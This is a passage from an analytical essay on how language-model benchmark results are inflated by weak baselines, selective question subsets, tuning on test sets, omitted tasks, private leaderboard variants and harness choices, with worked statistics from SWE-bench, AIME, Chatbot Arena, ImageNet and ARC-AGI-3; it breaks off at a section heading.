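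Another of the seven papers made a clearer correction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reported that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent on MATH-500. An earlier version discussed the role of format in the body, but its abstract gave these scores without the share of the gain that came from format. The abstract of the conference version adds that only 8.6 points of the gain go beyond format correction. The other 29.0 points, about three quarters of the gain, therefore came from teaching the model to format its answers properly. Wang and colleagues also found that format accounted for a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full data set.

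Their figures imply that the untrained model would have scored about 65.0 per cent with its format problems fixed. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7 per cent. The three defensible baselines for this model on the same benchmark range from 36.0 to 65.0 per cent, so the trained model can appear to have gained between 8.6 and 37.6 points.

Researchers can also weaken a baseline by giving it a smaller budget than the trained model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists this as one reason to doubt many headline gains. It adds that training may raise a score by making a model guess at questions it would previously have declined to answer.

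### Practice in 2026

Some recent papers are more careful. *RScale* (2026), which tests a way to run large models more efficiently, used eight seeds and a paired test for each comparison. It found no significant difference in nine comparisons and notes that five of these used AIME sets too small to distinguish gains of 1 to 2.5 points from noise. However, because the test pairs runs by seed, it shows only whether a gain would recur on the same questions, not whether it would extend to others.

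Other papers have improved their averaging more than their reporting of uncertainty. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) averages eight runs but omits most standard deviations from its tables for lack of space, reporting only that they were below 5 per cent on AIME and smaller on other benchmarks. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) bases its main results on one training run per configuration and describes this as common practice. When the experiments on its smallest model were repeated with five seeds, the average gain across benchmarks persisted, but on AIME 2024 the older method scored 9.3 ± 2.8 and the new one 10.0 ± 2.6.

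*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) repeated its training with three seeds, and one model's AIME 2024 score rose from 8.89 ± 1.92 to 15.56 ± 1.92. These figures match the older method solving two, three and three of the 30 problems in its three runs, and the new one solving four, five and five. The direction is consistent, but two decimal places suggest far too much precision for a gain of two problems. The paper's larger benchmarks support the method better.

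In a 2026 replication, Xu and colleagues tested three rounds of self-training, in which Qwen3-8B learned from its own answers. They also ran an untrained copy through the same tests, a check that few replications include. As evidence of new ability, some papers report the share of previously unsolved problems that a model solves at least once after training. Xu and colleagues checked this statistic by drawing 128 answers to each of 60 AIME problems from the untrained copy, then doing so again. The copy failed every attempt at 25 problems the first time but solved 7 of those 25 the second time. This would count as a 28 per cent expansion, although the model had not changed.

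Each of the seven problems had exactly one right answer out of 128, so requiring two right answers reduced the false expansion to zero in that comparison, which used a single repeat. But Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model eleven separate times, which gave them 110 ordered pairs to compare. Across all of these pairs, the average expansion under the stricter rule was still 5.8 per cent.

With the original rule, self-training by majority vote produced expansions of 36.4, 16.7 and 19.2 per cent with three training seeds. These gains might be noise, because the untrained model produced expansions of 0 to 36.4 per cent by chance. Learning from a stronger model clearly had an effect, with expansions of 54.5 to 66.7 per cent, well above that range. Most of the data for the comparison with the untrained model came from baseline tests that the team had to run anyway.

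## Choosing which questions count

When Xu and colleagues counted only the problems that a model had failed before, the model seemed to improve although nothing about it had changed. Researchers often test on part of a benchmark, usually for good reasons. The effect on the score depends on how they choose that part:

| How researchers choose the questions | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| At random, to save money | Right on average, but noisier |
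| By difficulty, with a rule fixed in advance | Right for hard questions, and usually lower than the full score |
| By leaving out tasks that their software can't run | Too high or too low, depending on how the model would have done on those tasks |
| After seeing results | Biased towards whatever guided the choice |

### Retesting only the failures

Suppose a team runs a baseline once, keeps the questions it got wrong and tries a new method on those. The baseline's score on them is zero by construction, so the method looks good if it solves any. But a second run of the baseline would solve some too, because a model's answers to the same question can vary between runs. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes such inconsistency in leading models even on tasks that people find simple.

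Let p be the baseline's chance of solving a particular question. The probability that it fails the question and then solves it on a rerun is (1 − p)p. If E stands for the average over all questions in the benchmark, the rerun solves this share of the failures:

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

If the model has the same probability p = 0.5 of solving each question, a rerun solves on average half of the questions that the first run failed (0.25 / 0.5). If 50 questions have p = 0.9 and another 50 have p = 0.1, the first run fails about 5 of the easy questions and 45 of the hard ones. The rerun then solves an average of 4.5 from each group, or 9 of the 50 failures (18 per cent). If the model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, the rerun solves none of the failures. The baseline scores 50 per cent on the full benchmark in all three cases, so readers can't tell from that score alone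 how many failures a rerun would solve.

The formula can also be written as m − V / (1 − m), where m is the baseline's average accuracy and V is the variance of p across questions. The share of failures that the rerun solves therefore never exceeds m. For R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, the variances worked out earlier give 0.069 / 0.713, or 10 per cent, which is about two of the 21 problems it fails in a typical run.

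Rerunning the full benchmark doesn't raise the score on average, because the new run also fails some questions that the first run got right. A team that retests only the failed questions misses those losses. Similarly, when the self-correction loops of 2023 used the correct answers to decide when to stop, they couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one.

The team can remove the effect of luck by rerunning the baseline on the selected questions and comparing the method with that second run, or by selecting questions with one set of runs and scoring both methods on another. Either way, the subset still consists of questions that the baseline is bad at. Suppose models A and B each always solve a different half of a benchmark. On the questions that A fails, B scores 100 per cent and A scores zero, however often the team reruns them. Only a test on the full benchmark would show that the two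 models are equally good overall.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) built a set of very hard questions by deliberately selecting ones that models failed. It asked contributors to submit a question with an exact answer only if every model in a panel got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Later tests still gave low but non-zero scores, which the paper attributes to randomness in the models and to lucky guesses. Requiring several failures weakens the rerun effect but may not remove it. In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, a third run would solve 11 per cent of the questions that the model had failed twice. If the model had a 0.5 chance of solving each question, a third run would still solve half of them.

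Some recent papers on retrying answers discuss this problem. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models looked for defects in written reasoning, and the program retried the answers they flagged. Accuracy on 877 flagged answers rose from 57.6 to 76.2 per cent with detailed feedback and to 71.2 per cent with sparser feedback. *Reasoning Jury* acknowledges that it did not include a blind retry, so the gains include any benefit of trying again. The five-point difference between the two kinds of feedback is more informative because both were tested on the same answers.

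The effect can also be small. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) includes a control that told small models only that their answer was wrong and asked again, and accuracy rose by 2.45 per cent on average. The same problem affects questions selected because a model got them right. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) counted problems as easy if three Claude models had each solved them once, but on some benchmarks the smallest model could not reliably solve them again.

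### A hundred hard puzzles

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) chose its test questions by a rule that did not depend on how a baseline happened to perform. The paper tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which a player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Yao, Yu and colleagues took 1,362 puzzles from a website that sorts them by how long people need to solve them, and tested on numbers 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard but not the hardest.

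Tree of Thoughts chose the Game of 24 and two other tasks because they were hard for GPT-4. But GPT-4 solved only 4 per cent of the Game of 24 puzzles when it wrote out its steps, so rerunning it on the ones it failed could have solved at most 4 per cent of them.

In this game, the partial solutions that Tree of Thoughts searches are equations, which the model itself proposes and rates. The baselines used several different ways of counting a success:

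| Procedure | How it counts a success | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Average over 100 samples | 7.3 |
| Written steps | Average over 100 samples | 4.0 |
| Written steps with a vote | Most frequent of 100 answers is right | 9.0 |
| Direct answer with up to 10 revisions | True feedback on each answer decides whether to revise | 27 |
| Direct answer, best of 100 | Any of 100 samples is right | 33 |
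| Written steps, best of 100 | Any of 100 samples is right | 49 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one partial solution | Final answer is right | 45 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | Final answer is right | 74 |

The abstract compares the search's 74 per cent success rate with 4 per cent for a single attempt with written steps, but the search generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle and the single attempt about 67. The last baseline in the table, a hundred such attempts, is closer to the search in tokens, at about 6,700 per puzzle, although it cost $0.47 per puzzle and the search cost $0.74.

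A user could achieve the best-of-100 scores in this game, because a few lines of code can check whether an equation uses the four numbers and equals 24. The 49 per cent score is therefore a realistic baseline, although Yao and colleagues call these scores an oracle setup, which suggests that a user could not achieve them. Tree of Thoughts still beats that baseline by 25 points, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance on 100 puzzles, but much smaller than the 70-point gap in the abstract.

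The advantage was much smaller on ordinary questions. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on 100 random questions from GSM8K and 100 from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend heavily on background knowledge. The score rose from 86 to 90 per cent on GSM8K and from 82 to 83 on StrategyQA. Yao and colleagues had expected little improvement, because GPT-4 already did well on such tasks, and they recommend the method for problems where writing out steps is not enough. Both results count against treating the 74 per cent as evidence about reasoning in general.

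Later papers did not all use the same puzzles. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) also used puzzles 901 to 1,000, which makes its scores easier to compare with those of Yao and colleagues. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) started from the same 1,362 puzzles but tested on 137 drawn at random across the range of difficulty and used the other 1,225 for training. Its "Game of 24" scores are for an easier set, although the task has the same name.

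### Tasks that would not run

Programming benchmarks require researchers to install old software and run its tests, and this doesn't always work. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by human reviewers. OpenAI left out 23 problems whose solutions would not run on its systems, so the score covers only 477. It listed the missing problems and added that the score would be 52.1 per cent if they counted as failures.

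GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 per cent on 477 tasks, which make up 95.4 per cent of the benchmark. Its score on the full benchmark would be between 52.1 per cent, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 56.7 per cent, if it solved them all. Omitting tasks is fairly harmless if they fail to run whatever the model writes. It would seriously bias the score if researchers dropped tasks because the model's own program crashed, since they would be discarding failures.

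Comparing models also requires testing them on the same tasks. OpenAI reported a gain of 21.4 points over GPT-4o's score of 33.2 per cent. It had given the same score for GPT-4o when it released the benchmark in August 2024, apparently for all 500 tasks. If it reused that score, the gain on the full set could be from 18.9 to 23.5 points, and the two models may also have run in different harnesses.

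Developers left out different numbers of tasks. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that GPT-5's score also used 477 tasks, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's used 489, and that Anthropic later fixed the problems and ran all 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16. It calculates that this would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9 to 59.8, and could change any model's score by at most 3.2 points. The real effect is probably small, since models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

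### What became of the benchmark

Problems with the other 477 tasks turned out to be more serious than the omission of the 23. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks, so the models had seen parts of the benchmark in training. Many tasks also had descriptions that left out a requirement or tests that rejected correct programs.

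OpenAI found such flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, or 59.4 per cent. It audited only tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and broken tasks are more common among these. The 82 tasks make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may contain more flawed ones.

Deleting the 82 tasks would also leave the benchmark biased. The score of a model that solved 400 of the 500 tasks, but none of the 82, would rise from 80 to 96 per cent. Most tasks whose tests accept wrong programs would remain, because models tend to pass them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes publishing audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset, which would let readers see how much deleting tasks changes the scores.

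OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating, from an audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. That estimate covers the whole public set, so it is not directly comparable with the 59.4 per cent figure. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

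### Picking questions to pick a winner

Researchers who already have results for every question can find a subset that favours almost any strong method. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, measured this for ten algorithms that learn to control robots and simulated bodies from recorded data. They drew 8,000 random subsets from a suite of 57 data sets and checked which algorithm came first in each by two averages. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first by both averages in 24.7 per cent of subsets with 10 data sets and 15.5 per cent of subsets with 20.

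Omi and colleagues then searched the subsets for favourable ones. For each of three algorithms, they found groups of 10 to 12 data sets on which it clearly ranked first. One well-known paper in the field had used 12, so a selected group would not look suspiciously small. Researchers can search results for reasoning methods in the same way, although the algorithms in this study are not language models.

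Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, found that large gaps between language models survive a change of questions, but small ones often don't. They rescored models on half the questions of five benchmarks, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty. The overall rankings hardly changed, but when two models from different families had scored within one point of each other, a random half reversed their order in 11 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Keeping the questions that least favoured particular model families reversed the order in 31 to 47 per cent of cases. They did not choose these questions to help any one model, and a team that did could presumably reverse more of the close results it cared about.

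Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that rankings on MMLU vary more between subjects than between prompt wordings. A paper that tests many prompts on three subjects may therefore have neglected the larger source of variation.

Selecting questions by their results can be fair if the rule treats all the compared methods alike. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing among 50 answers to each question from Humanity's Last Exam. They reported dropping questions for which none of the 50 answers was right, since no method could choose correctly there. On the remaining 649, a random choice scored 52.1 per cent and their method scored 54.3. Dropping the questions does not change the ranking, but it raises both scores and widens the gap between them. If half the questions had been dropped, for example, the scores on the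 full set would be about 26 and 27 per cent.

### Why test on part of a benchmark

Differences between methods are easier to detect on hard questions, where there is more room for improvement. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 questions nearly every time, and a new method raises its accuracy on the other 100 from 20 to 60 per cent. A random sample of 100 questions would contain about ten hard ones, so the method would solve only about four more, which could easily be chance. On the 100 hard questions it would solve 40 more. The gain on the whole benchmark is those 40 percentage points multiplied by the share of hard questions, one tenth, which gives 4 points. A paper that reports only the hard subset should state that share and how it defined "hard". SWE-bench Verified sorts tasks by human estimates of how long each fix would take, with under 15 minutes for its 196 easy tasks and over an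 hour for its 45 hard ones.

Small samples make expensive methods affordable to test. Yao and colleagues' main search cost $0.74 per puzzle, or about $74 for 100 puzzles, and would have cost about $1,000 for all 1,362. Debate is similarly expensive, which helps to explain why its early tests used only 100 questions. A random sample of that size can detect a 25-point difference, but not a two-point one.

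A small selection of whole data sets can also preserve most of a ranking. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) compared rankings on small and full collections in three fields. For time-series classification, most of the improvement in agreement came with the first ten data sets, and agreement had nearly levelled off by 20. Choosing dissimilar data sets usually worked better than choosing at random for time-series classification and language tasks, but not reliably for recommendation systems. Shrinking a benchmark to the questions that best separate models is riskier. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports that four of 12 models could rank first on a full benchmark, depending on the test settings. The average was 5.1 models with 100 random questions and 5.7 with the 100 questions that best separated the models. The second average was higher because those questions were often the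 ones whose results depended on the settings.

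## Choosing the best variant on the test questions

Researchers can also keep every question and choose among variants of their method. Someone developing a debate method might try five prompts, three temperatures, two settings for the number of rounds and two rules for selecting the final answer, which makes 60 variants. If they run all 60 on the benchmark and publish the best score, that score is probably too high. The top variant may be good, but it has usually been lucky too, so its score tends to fall on new data. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

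### Ten identical variants

Suppose a team runs V equally good variants once each, and each score differs from the true accuracy by a random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all V scores are less than x standard errors above the true accuracy is Φ(x)^V, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With ten variants, this chance is one half at x = 1.5, because Φ(1.5) is 0.933 and 0.933^10 is 0.5. So the best of ten equally good variants scores more than 1.5 standard errors too high half the time, and 1.54 standard errors too high on average.

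| Equally good variants | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 10.8 |

The last column uses the run-to-run error that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for R1-Distill-1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. If a team ran this same model ten times, treated each run as a different variant and picked the best score, it would see an apparent gain of 7.4 points on average. By comparison, DeepScaleR's training, which did improve the model, raised its score by 8.3 points.

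Averaging ten runs of each variant would cut the error in each score to 1.5 points and the amount by which luck inflates the best score to 2.3 points. More runs can't remove all of this inflation, because variants that are equally good at competition mathematics in general may score differently on these 30 problems. If the variants' chances of solving each problem have a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier illustration of paired comparisons, the best of ten would still look about 3.3 points better than it is, however many times the team ran them.

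### Sixty chances of a false success

A significance test doesn't help if the team applies it to every variant and reports the one that passes. With 60 independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real effect, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^60, or 95 per cent.

Real variants are related, which lowers this figure. Two prompts that differ by one word will probably suit the same questions. Papers also tend to compare all their variants with the same baseline run, so an unlucky baseline run makes all 60 variants look better, and a lucky one makes them all look worse. If the shared baseline run is the only connection between the variants, and the team tests only for gains, the chance of a false success falls to about 50 per cent. Overlap between analyses also lowered the risk in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues. The true rate therefore can't be calculated from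 the number of variants alone, but it is well above 5 per cent unless the variants are nearly identical.

### How much of the lead is real

Choosing the best variant is still sensible, because variants usually differ in quality and the winner is likely to be one of the better ones. Suppose their true accuracies also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation t, and each score has standard error s. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the typical variant is

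t² / (t² + s²)

With ten variants and t = 2 points, the highest-scoring variant on 30 problems, where s is 4.8, leads the average variant by about 8.0 points, of which 1.2 are real. On 1,000 problems of the same kind, s is about 0.8 and the lead is 3.3 points, of which 2.8 are real, so the larger test finds a better variant even though the measured gain is smaller.

The error comes from reporting the winning variant's score on the questions the team used to choose it. It is worse if the new method gets more variants than the baseline. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two systems whose variants all had the same true accuracy of about 59.6 per cent. System A had between three and 50 variants, system B always had three, and both answered the same 500 questions.

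| Variants of system A | Average excess in A's best score, in points | How often A beats B, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76.4 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86.3 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94.0 |

The last column follows from counting. If 53 variants are equally good, each is equally likely to come first, and 50 of them belong to A, so A should win 50 times in 53, or 94 per cent. Error bars around the winning score don't correct for this advantage. In another of their simulations, with 50 equally good candidates, the usual 95 per cent interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49.3 per cent of the time, and lay entirely above it in every other case.

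### Scoring the whole tuning procedure

Zhang and colleagues argue that a paper should estimate a different quantity. The winner's score describes how one variant did on the questions used to choose it. Someone who wants to use the method needs to know what to expect from the whole procedure: take a sample of questions, search for a good variant with a budget B, deploy the variant that the search returns, and apply it to new questions. In simplified notation, the target is

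θ(B) = E[score of â(B, D) on a new question]

where D is the sample of questions used for tuning and â(B, D) is the variant that the search returns. The average E covers different samples D, the randomness of the search and the new question. If there is no search, â is fixed and this is just the method's ordinary accuracy.

Estimating θ(B) directly would mean repeating the search many times. Their protocol, SIREN, is a cheaper substitute that starts after a single search has finished:

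1. The team freezes a shortlist of candidates from the search and scores each one on a separate pool of questions that the search never used.
2. It splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. It gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(a/τ), where a is the candidate's accuracy on the scoring half and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best candidates.
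4. It averages the candidates' accuracies on the held-out half, using these weights. The result is the expected score of someone who picks one candidate at random with these probabilities.
5. It repeats the split, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.
6. To get a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the questions 2,000 times and works out how far the estimate moves. Each question counts in two ways, through the held-out scores and through its effect on the candidates' weights.

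The third step uses weights because, if the team picked only the top candidate in each split, a tiny change in the scores could switch the winner, and the usual formula for the uncertainty does not account for that jump. When two candidates were close in quality, nominal 95 per cent intervals based on picking the top one contained the true value as little as 89.8 per cent of the time. With weights, the intervals contained it between 93.7 and 96.0 per cent of the time.

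SIREN does not fully estimate θ(B), because its guarantees apply to one finished search and its frozen shortlist and leave out how much the result would change if the team searched again. Zhang and colleagues reran a search on five samples of tuning questions and compared the average result with SIREN's target. The difference was about half a point, but its confidence interval ran from −3.0 to 1.9, too wide to show that the two agree. The protocol also needs many spare questions. The simulations that test its intervals use at least 100, whereas a team with only AIME's 30 problems would have 15 for the weights and 15 for the score, even if it had tuned on something else.

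### The optimism in real tuning

Zhang and colleagues also measured the winner's curse in practice. They tuned prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using either random search or DSPy, a program that optimises prompts automatically. With four search budgets, this made 176 combinations. They compared each reported score with a common reference, the expected result of SIREN's weighted rule. These are the average differences in percentage points:

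| Questions and search | Winner's score on the whole pool | Winner's score on held-out halves | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | 0.93 |

Much of the 1.0 to 3.1 points in the first column of numbers comes from how the reference is weighted, not from the winner's curse. The experiments set τ to 1 and measure accuracy from 0 to 1, so a candidate that scores 40 per cent gets only exp(0.1) = 1.11 times the weight of one that scores 30. The reference is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, including candidates that nobody would deploy. With random search at the smallest budget, for example, the winning prompt for Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.4 per cent in mathematics and the reference was 21.3. When the team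 chose the winner on one half of the questions, it still scored 32.3 on the other half.

The last column is a better guide to luck, because both scores come from deploying the winner. It is probably somewhat too high, since a choice based on half the questions picks the best candidate less reliably. An appendix gives a lower figure of 0.22 points, the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds the expected result of choosing a winner on fresh questions. That figure is probably too low, because the "fresh" questions were redrawn from the same pool and each chosen candidate was scored at its average on that pool. A candidate that was lucky on the whole pool would still benefit from that luck in this check.

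The true optimism in these experiments is therefore likely to be between 0.2 and 0.9 points, which is what the earlier arithmetic suggests for a large test such as the law set, with its 1,101 questions. In the same appendix, the winner's score and SIREN each correctly indicated whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 165 of the 176 combinations, when each was judged against its own target. SIREN's advantage here therefore depends largely on whether a user would deploy the winner or a random pick from the shortlist.

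### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies can also test many variants and publish one. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let some companies test several unreleased models at once and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google that were tested between January and March 2025. Meta tested all 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and had another 16 on the Arena's image leaderboard. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

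Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after their own model seemed to get too few votes. They could not measure what Meta gained because they could not see the scores of its private variants, so they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other developers scored between them.

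Each of these scores has a margin of error of about 21 points. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and two identical models would typically differ by 12. The 17-point gap is therefore an ordinary result of chance, as the experiment set out to show. Publishing the better of two such scores raises the reported result by about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would raise it by more than 20, even if all 27 were the same model.

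Singh and colleagues also simulated larger searches, but they report the results inconsistently. Their summary of findings gives a gain of roughly 100 points from ten variants, while their description of the simulation gives about 50 points from 20. Neither figure measures luck alone, because the simulated variants differed in quality. Real variants also differ in quality. The team submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably preferred the second version.

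A company that releases the version voters prefer has improved its product, at least by the Arena's standard, and that part of the gain should persist as new votes come in. The part due to luck would disappear if the leaderboard calculated the public score only from votes cast after the company had made its choice. Even then, companies that could test only one version would be at a disadvantage, because they would have fewer chances to find one that voters like. Singh and colleagues add that the model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

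### Test sets that survived reuse

By this reasoning, scores on old benchmarks should be badly inflated, since thousands of researchers have used them to choose models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled images that researchers had relied on heavily for almost ten years. They built new test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran a wide range of old and new models on them.

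Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the gaps between them grew. For ImageNet, the relation was approximately

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

and for CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. One of the best ImageNet models, for instance, had led an older one by 8.7 points on the original images, and led it by 10.3 on the new ones.

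If years of choosing models on the old images had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came from the most rounds of tuning, and the slope would be below 1. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. As evidence, they built three ImageNet test sets from the same collection of photographs. The sets differed in how consistently annotators had matched each photograph to its label. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one, 3.2 lower on the second and 2.1 higher on the third. They acknowledge that reuse could have inflated all the models' scores by a similar amount, which this comparison would not detect.

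They offer two tentative explanations for the lack of harm. Researchers may build only on clear improvements, a practice that resembles the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's algorithm for protecting competitions by limiting what contestants learn from the test set. The models may also be so similar that researchers have few distinct ones to choose among.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants can submit many entries and see their scores on one part of the test data, while a second part, used only once, decides the final ranking. If contestants had tuned their entries to the first part, their scores should have dropped on the second. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting across many kinds of data and model.

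### Does this apply to thirty questions?

The size of the test set explains much of the reassuring result on ImageNet. The best model's original accuracy, 82.9 per cent, has a standard error of less than 0.2 points. Even if researchers had picked the best of 1,000 equally good models, luck would have added only about 3.2 standard errors, or a little over half a point. The models that Recht and colleagues compared ranged from 21 to 83 per cent accuracy, so that much luck could barely affect their order. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, choosing the best of ten variants is enough to add 7.4 points.

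Even on ImageNet, the ranking was less reliable where scores were close. The model that originally ranked first led the fourth-placed model by 0.4 points. On the new images, both scores rounded to 72.2 per cent, but the former leader ranked third and the other model first. Reasoning papers often base their claims on gaps that are small compared with the error on their benchmark, so they are better compared with these close pairs than with the whole range of models.

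The Kaggle study also named small test sets as a possible cause of overfitting, according to a review published by the conference NeurIPS (2019). The reviewer asked for a recommended minimum size.

The other explanations might partly apply here. Variants of one reasoning method are often very similar, which leaves less to choose among, although separate random draws would still give them different scores. Building only on clear improvements would also help, but on 30 problems a difference of two standard errors between single runs is about 14 points, and few researchers wait for a gain that large.

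The retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues also suggest this. For example, LIMR's gain on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025. Choosing a variant by its score on the older problems could cause this, but so could training data that contained them. To separate the two, a team could take a fixed model, choose the best of many prompts and temperatures on half of a new set of problems, and measure how much of its lead over the other variants remains on the other half.

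## One model with several headline scores

A company that announces a model can choose among test set-ups as well as among variants. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover by acting. It achieved this score in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard harness, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses for models from every company, it scored 70.3 per cent.

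Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both scores along with those of two rivals. In per cent, they are:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Fable's adapted score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't mention the harness. The table's scores for the other two models match their adapted scores, so Fable's is presumably an adapted score too. Reports in November had put Fable's standard score at 79 per cent, which would not change the order of the models.

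Fable leads Astra by 10.9 points in the standard harness and trails it by 2.3 in the adapted one. Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard score would give Astra an 18.8-point lead, a gap found in neither harness. Argon trails Fable by 31 points in the standard harness but is almost level with it in the adapted one, where all three models score so close to the maximum that the games barely distinguish them.

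### What the adapter changes

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the fullest account of the two harnesses, though it covers the model's predecessor. In the standard harness, the model writes notes as it plays, and the program carries forward only what the model saved. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read. When a conversation gets long, the adapter condenses it so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

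Both harnesses use the same scoring, which depends on the number of actions. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the human testers who completed it. A model scores 100 per cent only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than that median. Since the baseline leaves out testers who failed a level, an average person would score well below 100. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at 48 per cent on the public games.

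ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. These are the scores on its semi-private games in per cent, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
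| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, were the best in each harness and came from different effort levels. At equal effort, the adapter added between 35.9 points (at max effort) and 80.5 points (at low effort).

In most of the earlier cases, a method scored higher partly because it used more computation. A bigger budget can't explain the gap here, because the higher-scoring setup cost less at every effort level, and less than half as much at high effort. On games the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter.

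Preserved reasoning may not explain all of the gain either, because the adapter added 61.5 points even with the effort set to none. If the model did little private reasoning at that setting, there was little to preserve, and much of the gain probably came from how the adapter handles long conversations.

### Is the adapted test fairer?

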